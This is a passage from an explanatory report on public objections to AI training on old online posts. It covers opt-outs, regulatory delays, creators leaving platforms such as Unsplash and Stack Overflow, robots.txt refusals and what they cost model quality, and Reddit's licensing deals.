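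One person had just learned that an AI company had been training on a platform's comments for two years, and assumed there was no way to opt out. Another complained that an email provider had turned on training by default and tied it to a useful feature, and planned to leave after twenty years as a customer. Someone else kept a dated log of privacy settings because app updates kept reversing them. A user who tried to object said the company wanted screenshots proving that its models held personal information about the user. One person who disliked contributing to AI at all asked about filters that could keep it from taking in lists and CVs.

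These accounts record what people believed. Some people may have misunderstood what the company was doing, but a company can still lose customers over a mistaken belief. Rowe and colleagues put all these complaints in one category, so their figures can't show whether late notice, awkward settings or the training itself bothers people most.

Companies can fix some of these problems more easily than others. An email provider can ask before it switches training on, and an app can leave users' settings unchanged. But someone who doesn't want to contribute to AI would be satisfied only if the company left their data out. For old posts, even complaints about notice are hard to fix, because it is too late to tell people before they post.

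Objections to the use itself can also be conditional. In the summer of 2026, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed 20 people for *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026). All were active on Mastodon or Bluesky, social networks that spread control among many servers and service providers. The researchers described seven possible AI features, such as post summaries and grammar correction, and asked participants to think aloud about each.

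None of the features involved training on users' posts, but some participants still brought up training on other people's work without permission, energy use and the concentration of wealth. One considered the social harms of generative AI "pretty indisputable", but said that fair consent and payment for training data could change some of their opinions. Another cared more about whether large corporations controlled the infrastructure. So someone who refuses in a survey may be willing to agree on better terms, or may not be persuaded by any payment. Twelve of the 20 participants had technical experience with these networks, and many people join them to get away from large companies, so the interviews are a poor guide to how common each view is.

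### Delays, withdrawals and departures

In Europe, disapproval has delayed developers. Meta started training on European posts eleven months later than planned, after noyb complained and Ireland's regulator asked for a pause. Decision Marketing's *Only 7% of Meta users agree with AI data grab policy* attributes the pause to mass complaints about the opt-out.

When Meta resumed its plan to train on users' posts, it promised to honour the objections it had received the first time. That kept some people's posts out, but the delay only postponed training on the posts of people who had never objected.

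These complaints had an effect because the law let a regulator act on them. Regulators' questions also delayed LinkedIn's training in Britain for a little over a year and Meta's in Brazil for about two months. Australian senators criticised Meta just as sharply but had no such law to rely on, and Australians got no opt-out. Perhaps public anger can delay training only where there is a legal way to act on it.

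Companies have given way faster over uses that people could see. On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator with a feature that let anyone make AI pictures from the photos on public Instagram accounts, which were included by default. PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram AI tagging tool* (2026) reports that Meta removed the feature three days later, after users objected. Generating new pictures from people's photos isn't the same as training on them. People can imagine a stranger putting their face into an embarrassing scene much more easily than they can picture what training does with it. In November Meta also indefinitely delayed its new commercial terms, as Tameez reported, but in that case the pressure came largely from publishers.

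Legal payments are a poor measure of lost trust. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement compensated copyright holders whose books had been pirated. The damages a Seoul court awarded to Scatter Lab's users are a better measure, because ordinary people sued over the use of their own messages. But those messages were private, so the case can't show how many people would sue over a public photo.

Platforms rarely publish how many people lock their profiles or delete their accounts over AI training. Some of the best evidence on people leaving comes from a study of photographers. In 2020 the stock photo site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 pictures for training commercial AI systems. Alexander Staub, Christian Peukert and colleagues compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release.

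According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, the photographers in the dataset later uploaded about 40 percent fewer new pictures than the others and were more likely to leave the site. They were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars AI training on its images. The drop in uploads grew after August 2022, when image generators became widely available.

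Nobody asked the photographers why they had changed their behaviour. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, so many of them were probably protecting their income as well as expressing a loss of trust. The woman with one beach photo has no such income to protect. The loss also fell on Unsplash, which had released the pictures. The photographers had no accounts to close with an outside developer who trained on them, so a scraper may lose much less from public disapproval than a platform does.

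X users may have reacted similarly. *How do terms of service influence social media users dynamics* (2026), a Boston University thesis, studied an update to X's terms that allowed AI training on users' content by default. It found that engagement fell and more people intended to move to another network, with anxiety spreading from creators to other users. The abstract doesn't quantify either change, and many people who intend to leave never do. If this was the November 2024 update, it also took effect ten days after a US presidential election in which X's owner, Elon Musk, had campaigned for the winner, when some users had political reasons to leave.

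Programmers on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow protested too, by trying to delete their old answers. Deleting answers hurts future readers as well as AI companies.

### Do the people who stay agree?

People can keep using generative AI while objecting to how companies might train it. S&P Global (2026) reports a representative survey in which 54 percent of American consumers had used generative AI, and a third of those users did so every day. The most common concern about its future in the same survey was the privacy of people's own data, at 51.3 percent. More than half of Loakman and Lin's public respondents used chatbots in their free time, and 90 percent of the group opposed training without consent, so some must have done both.

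Privacy researchers call the gap between people's stated concerns and their behaviour the privacy paradox. Objecting in a survey is easy, while leaving a social network can mean losing touch with friends or clients. One interpretation is that people's behaviour shows what they really care about, so developers can safely ignore the surveys.

The sceptic's view has held up well so far as a business forecast, since there is no good evidence that a large social network has lost a substantial share of its users over AI training alone. It is much weaker as a claim that users accept the practice. Some of those who stay surely don't mind, but others have nowhere comparable to go, and some have given up. A count of active accounts would not distinguish the Reddit user who assumed that no opt-out existed from a contented customer.

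Leaving also achieves less when the posts are old, because it can't undo earlier training. The woman with the holiday photo would lose her contacts and her album and get little in return, so her decision to stay is very weak evidence that she agrees. The Unsplash photographers had a better choice, because they could move to a service that barred training without leaving the company's platform altogether. Those whose work was in the dataset were much more likely to move.

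Chatbot use is weak evidence of agreement for a similar reason. A person can use a chatbot at work and still think that its developer should have asked for the training data. Refusing to use the chatbot would not remove anyone's posts from that data. The privacy concern in the S&P Global survey may also be about what people type into chatbots now rather than their old posts.

### Old posts or AI in general?

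Many people who object to training on old posts also dislike AI for other reasons. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 83 percent of the public group thought AI was having a negative effect on society. Dislike has also grown in areas unrelated to personal photos. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two representative surveys in Switzerland, one of 1,514 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the other of 1,488 people in summer 2023, after its release. Acceptance of AI fell in four of the seven decision-making scenarios, and more people wanted humans to oversee the decisions.

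Bluesky's developers met the same hostility in early 2026, when they released Attie, an AI tool that helps people design their own feeds. Mahinpei and colleagues report that Attie soon became the second-most-blocked account on the network. Users publicly expressed annoyance at the new AI features. A company that trained on old Bluesky posts would probably anger many of the same people, and it would be hard to tell how much of the reaction was to the use of the posts.

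General dislike of AI can't explain all the opposition, however. Among Loakman and Lin's practitioners, 64 percent opposed training without consent but only 46 percent thought AI was having a negative effect, so at least 18 percent opposed the training without taking that view of AI. The same subtraction for the public group gives at least 7 percent. Unpermitted training may also cause some of the dislike, since some of the people Mahinpei and colleagues interviewed gave it as a reason for disliking generative AI.

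The Unsplash comparison comes closest to separating photographers' reaction to having their work used for training from general dislike of AI. Both groups of photographers lived through the same boom in image generators and the same bad publicity, but only one group had pictures in the dataset, so general dislike of AI can't easily account for the difference between them. The pictures were already online when Unsplash released them for training, so this is a case of retroactive repurposing, though most of the photographers had probably uploaded them far more recently than 2009. Because the dataset contained only existing pictures, the comparison can't show whether photographers would have reacted just as strongly if Unsplash had started taking their new uploads without asking.

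## What happens to the supply of training data?

The Unsplash photographers responded to AI training by uploading fewer pictures. Website owners can also reduce the supply of training data by refusing crawlers, and since 2023 many of the largest sites have done so. In published tests, obeying these refusals has hardly lowered the general quality of small language models. The refusals matter more for competition and research, because some companies own large archives or can pay for access, while universities and small developers often can't.

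### Why a few refusals remove a lot of text

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues measured the first wave of refusals among sites in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training datasets built from Common Crawl's archive. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each dataset, about 3,950 sites after overlaps. They also drew a random sample from the roughly 10 million sites that appear in all three. For each site, they collected monthly copies of the robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024, using the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt file barred at least one AI developer or web archive from the whole site.

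The share of tokens in the three datasets that came from restricted sites rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent by April 2024. Among the largest sites, it rose in a year from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent. Terms of service restricted 45 to 55 percent of all tokens, but most crawlers don't follow them.

Restrictive robots.txt rules were much more common on large sites, appearing on 26.5 percent of the top 2,000 compared with 3.4 percent of a random sample. Suppose a dataset covers 10 million sites, and the 2,000 largest hold a tenth of the text. If 26.5 percent of the largest sites and 3.4 percent of the rest have such rules, excluding the 530 large sites removes about 2.7 percent of the text, and excluding some 340,000 others removes about 3.1 percent. In this example, a large site holds on average as much text as 555 of the others, and the total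 loss of 5.7 percent is close to what Longpre and colleagues measured.

These figures describe text that developers already had. C4, for example, comes from a crawl in April 2019, so text from a website that refused in 2024 stays in the dataset unless a developer removes it.

### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

Refusals spread fastest at the start. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted almost 125,000 sites with a rule for OpenAI's GPTBot in August 2023 and 578,000 by November. Those counts come from HTTP Archive, a project that regularly crawls millions of websites. The project's own chapter, *Generative AI*, reports that the share of robots.txt files naming GPTBot grew from 2.6 percent in 2024 to about 4.5 percent in 2025. The two sets of figures can't be read as a single trend, because 4.5 percent of the files would be only about 550,000 sites, fewer than Calvano counted in late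 2023.

The most visited sites are far more likely to block AI crawlers or opt out of AI training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found in late summer 2025 that 25.2 percent of the thousand most popular sites blocked GPTBot completely, compared with 10.6 percent of the top million. In October 2026, Lawenda found that 31.3 percent of the 131 German sites on his list that rank in the world's top 10,000 opted out of AI training, compared with under 1 percent of German sites overall.

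News publishers are the most likely to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) used archived files to track news sites with a good record for accuracy, and found that the share blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025. In November 2026, a live count by IPTC, the news industry's standards body, showed about half of 504 publishers blocking at least one (*AI preferences and opt-out signals*). The two samples contain different publishers, so the lower figure isn't evidence that blocking has declined, and it is unclear whether it kept growing in 2026.

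Demand for training data has grown. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that AI training accounted for 52 percent of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22 percent in spring 2025. Cloudflare has a financial interest in the subject because it sells protection against unwanted crawlers, but it also sees an unusually large share of the web's traffic.

Refusals may also change the mix of news in training data. Only 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' study blocked an AI crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4 percent of outlets with high ratings for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7 percent of those with low ratings. Both teams took their ratings from the same website, Media Bias/Fact Check, so their findings aren't fully independent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that highly rated outlets'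 share of the tokens in FineWeb, a cleaned English dataset made from Common Crawl, fell from 0.46 percent in the 2020 release to 0.26 percent in the 2025 release. Blocking may explain the fall, but so could changes in what publishers put online.

### What obeying refusals costs a model

A developer who obeys today's refusals has less text to train on, but its model isn't necessarily worse. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, using FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. They trained one model on the full dataset. For a second model, they removed every page that was off limits to AI crawlers in January 2025 under its site's robots.txt file, even if the copy was many years older than the refusal. The removed pages held 8 percent of the tokens. Both models had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens.

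On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 points, and the model trained without content whose owners had refused averaged 42.8. That small lead comes entirely from one test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the model trained on everything leads by a similarly small margin, 41.4 to 41.1.

To simulate a refusal by the whole news industry, Fan and colleagues then removed 1,158 news publishers from the second dataset, another 4 percent of its tokens. The average was 42.6, probably in part because other websites republish news. In the full dataset, 0.354 percent of documents shared a passage of 50 words with a page from *The New York Times*. After Fan and colleagues had removed the sites that refused, 0.267 percent still did. Republishing helps developers, but it also means that the newspaper's refusal lowered the share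 of matching documents by only about a quarter.

Specialist knowledge suffered more. Fan and colleagues took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that allowed it, and continued the training with and without medical sites that had refused. Including those sites raised its score on questions from biomedical research papers from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on public health and science facts from 44.5 to 46.9. The biomedical score didn't rise in a shorter version of the experiment, so the evidence for a medical gap is weak. A gap is still plausible, because a few publishers hold much of the medical literature and fewer websites repeat it.

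Other developers have since gone further and used only text that anyone may reuse. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including old books, government documents and open-source code. They trained two models of 7 billion weights on it, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. Those models were good in 2023 but are weak by today's standards. Apertus, the Swiss model whose developers applied recent refusals to old crawls, has up to 70 billion weights, so larger models can be built this way. But there is no unfiltered version to compare it with, so it doesn't show how much the filtering reduced performance.

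No published test appears to measure the gap for a model as large as those that leading companies sell. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with model size or as more sites refuse. The amount of text affected has probably already grown. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated that over 20 percent of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those pages. They sampled only from the million most visited sites, where refusals are more common, so their figure isn't directly comparable with Fan and colleagues' 8 percent.

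The loss from using only openly licensed text is also likely to be greater in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) describes the largest collection of openly licensed German text so far. It holds about 155 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what Kandpal and colleagues used for the shorter of their two training runs.

### Why older text has become more valuable

Humans wrote almost everything that people read online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, apart from machine translations and some automated spam, but much recent text is machine-written. HTTP Archive cites a Florida State University study that found "delves", a word chatbots often use, appeared 6,697 percent more often in research papers on PubMed in 2024 than in 2020. Counting words can show that AI has changed a large body of writing, but it can't reliably identify which papers AI helped write.

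A developer who wants human writing can therefore easily filter by date. A copy of a page that Common Crawl made in 2014 can't contain ChatGPT's prose. A live page dated 2014 is less certain, because its owner may have rewritten it since then.

Developers have a technical reason to care about the supply of human-written text. For a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Unusual material disappeared first, and the later models produced nonsense. No company trains its models quite like that, and other researchers have found that keeping the original human text in the mix largely prevents the decline. That finding also gives companies a reason to keep their old archives.

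Old text goes out of date. A programming answer from 2012 may describe software that nobody uses any more. To train models on anything new, AI developers depend on people continuing to write in public.

### Stack Overflow

Programmers have used Stack Overflow since 2008 to answer one another's questions for free. In May 2024 the company that runs it announced a partnership giving OpenAI access to its content. Some users protested by deleting their most popular answers or replacing them with complaints. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts.

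The site had the stronger legal position. Contributors publish their answers under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them, provided the user gives credit and shares any adapted version on the same terms. They can't withdraw that permission. This is why Kandpal and colleagues included answers from Stack Exchange, the network Stack Overflow belongs to. They acknowledge that an open licence doesn't necessarily mean the writer had AI training in mind. But someone who contributes under such a licence can know that she is leaving later uses open, as a biobank donor can and most users of a social network can't. The protesters may have accepted that and still objected to a company selling access to their unpaid work, or doubted that a chatbot would credit them.

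Activity on Stack Overflow has fallen sharply, but the decline began before the protest over the OpenAI deal. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that found a 25 percent drop within six months of ChatGPT's release, about a year before the deal. The drop was largest for the most widely used programming languages, for which chatbots tend to give the best answers.

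The kind of question that disappeared also suggests that chatbots were the main cause of the decline. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used an AI classifier to sort 54,600 Stack Overflow questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before generative AI arrived to about 6.7 percent three years later. If protest were the main cause, it would probably have stopped experienced contributors from answering rather than beginners from asking.

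Chatbots don't explain all of the decline in posting. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) counted 8,316 questions in 2022 and 873 in 2025 on Stack Exchange's site for developers who use Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. The typical wait for a first answer grew from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. But the site's most experienced members had been withdrawing before ChatGPT existed. Their share of accepted answers fell from 53.5 percent in 2020 to 10.9 percent in 2022. Interest in cryptocurrency also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

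Not every forum has declined. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared two groups of Reddit communities, those whose questions a chatbot could answer directly and others. It found no fall in posts in the months after ChatGPT's release, and the data rule out a drop of more than 3.4 percent. Another study found a fall of 8.3 percent in Reddit's advice communities, so the result may depend on which communities researchers choose. People may also go to Reddit for other people's experience and company, which they value less when they only want to fix an error in their code.

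Many programmers now ask a chatbot the questions they would once have posted on Stack Overflow. The company that runs the chatbot may keep the conversation, including the programmer's report of whether the answer worked, and may be able to train on it. Competitors and researchers can't see the conversation, whereas anyone could have read and learned from it on Stack Overflow.

### Who is paid for an archive?

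Reddit's licensing deals show how much an old archive can be worth. Before its stock market listing in 2024, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed a separate deal that May.

The people who wrote the posts received none of this money. At the time, Reddit held more than 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments, so the $203 million comes to about 1.2 cents per post or comment. If Reddit had passed on all of it at that rate, someone with 5,000 comments would have received about $60. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a training dataset for their labour, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. The price of a deal like Reddit's therefore reflects what access is worth to a few buyers more than the work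 that went into the posts.

News publishers sell access too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several others allowed OpenAI's crawlers but refused those of other popular AI companies. They attribute this to licensing agreements. Publishers had paid for most of the articles when they commissioned them, whereas Reddit paid its writers nothing, either when they wrote their posts or when it sold access to them.

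### Researchers, archives and small developers

A company that sells its archive has a reason to stop others from copying it for free. In August 2025 Reddit began blocking the Wayback Machine from most of its pages, after finding that AI companies had taken Reddit posts from the Wayback Machine. The block closed one way for AI companies to get posts without a paid deal, but historians may now find no independent copy of a discussion that someone later deletes.

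Many sites block web archives that have no plans to train AI models. A robots.txt file addresses crawlers by name and can't make an exception for research. *terms.txt* (2026) explains that the file also can't state a price or verify that a crawler calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot. A publisher who worries that AI companies will get its articles through Common Crawl has to block Common Crawl entirely, which shuts out the archive's other users too. In IPTC's count, 41.3 percent of publishers blocked Common Crawl, slightly more than blocked GPTBot, and about 11 percent blocked the Internet Archive.

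Longpre and colleagues report that Common Crawl has contributed to more than 10,000 research articles, many of them unrelated to building AI. Researchers who use it to study the web now miss many of the sites that object most strongly to AI training. Lawenda's Slovak sample showed how these omissions can distort even a study of refusals. According to Mozilla Foundation's *AI training can undermine the open web*, independent developers also lose access when sites try to stop large AI companies.

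Small developers face a further disadvantage because they started late. A company that crawled the web in 2020 can keep using its copies. A start-up can still get some older text by downloading Common Crawl's old files. But if it respects recent refusals, as the Swiss developers did, it gives up pages that its larger rivals have already trained on. It also can't easily pay Reddit the $60 million a year that other customers pay.

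Platforms that train on their own archives avoid most of these problems. Meta doesn't need a crawler to reach a Facebook post from 2009, so robots.txt doesn't restrict its access. Outsiders can't see posts behind a login, and such an archive becomes more valuable as more of the open web closes. If the woman's network becomes one of the few companies with seventeen years of captioned holiday photos, her old album helps it compete, whether or not she still uses the network.

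The disadvantage varies by company, because site owners often overlook lesser-known ones. Longpre and colleagues found that when a large site restricted at least one of the organisations they tracked, it restricted OpenAI in 91.5 percent of cases, but Cohere, a smaller developer, in only 52.3 percent. Cohere had access to the remaining sites mainly because their owners hadn't thought to name it, so it can't rely on keeping that access. Site owners who wanted to keep out all AI training probably don't know that they still allow Cohere.

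### Can licensed and synthetic data replace old posts?

Developers may come to need old posts less. They can license material from people who know it will be used for training, or use synthetic data, which is text written by another model. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a dataset that combines openly licensed text with synthetic exercises. Models trained on it did better than models trained on other openly licensed collections and came closer to matching those trained on unrestricted web text. In mathematics and coding, the MixtureVitae models matched or beat some models trained with far more computing power.

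Synthetic data works best in subjects such as programming and mathematics, because software can check whether a program runs or a calculation is correct. There is no comparable check for a personal account of caring for a dying parent, or for a warning that a particular washing machine leaks after two years.

Synthetic text may also depend indirectly on the old posts. If a model learned to write from billions of scraped pages, a dataset made from its answers contains none of those pages, but its quality depends partly on them. A developer who uses the dataset therefore still relies on the posts without copying them. Kandpal and colleagues left such text out of the Common Pile because nobody has settled whether a developer may put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

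Licensing deals have a different limit, since they usually cover content a company already controls. When Reddit licenses a comment from 2011, the buyer gets permission from Reddit but not from the person who wrote it. A developer could instead pay people to write new training material. This would provide clear consent and current knowledge, but it would cost much more than 1.2 cents an item.
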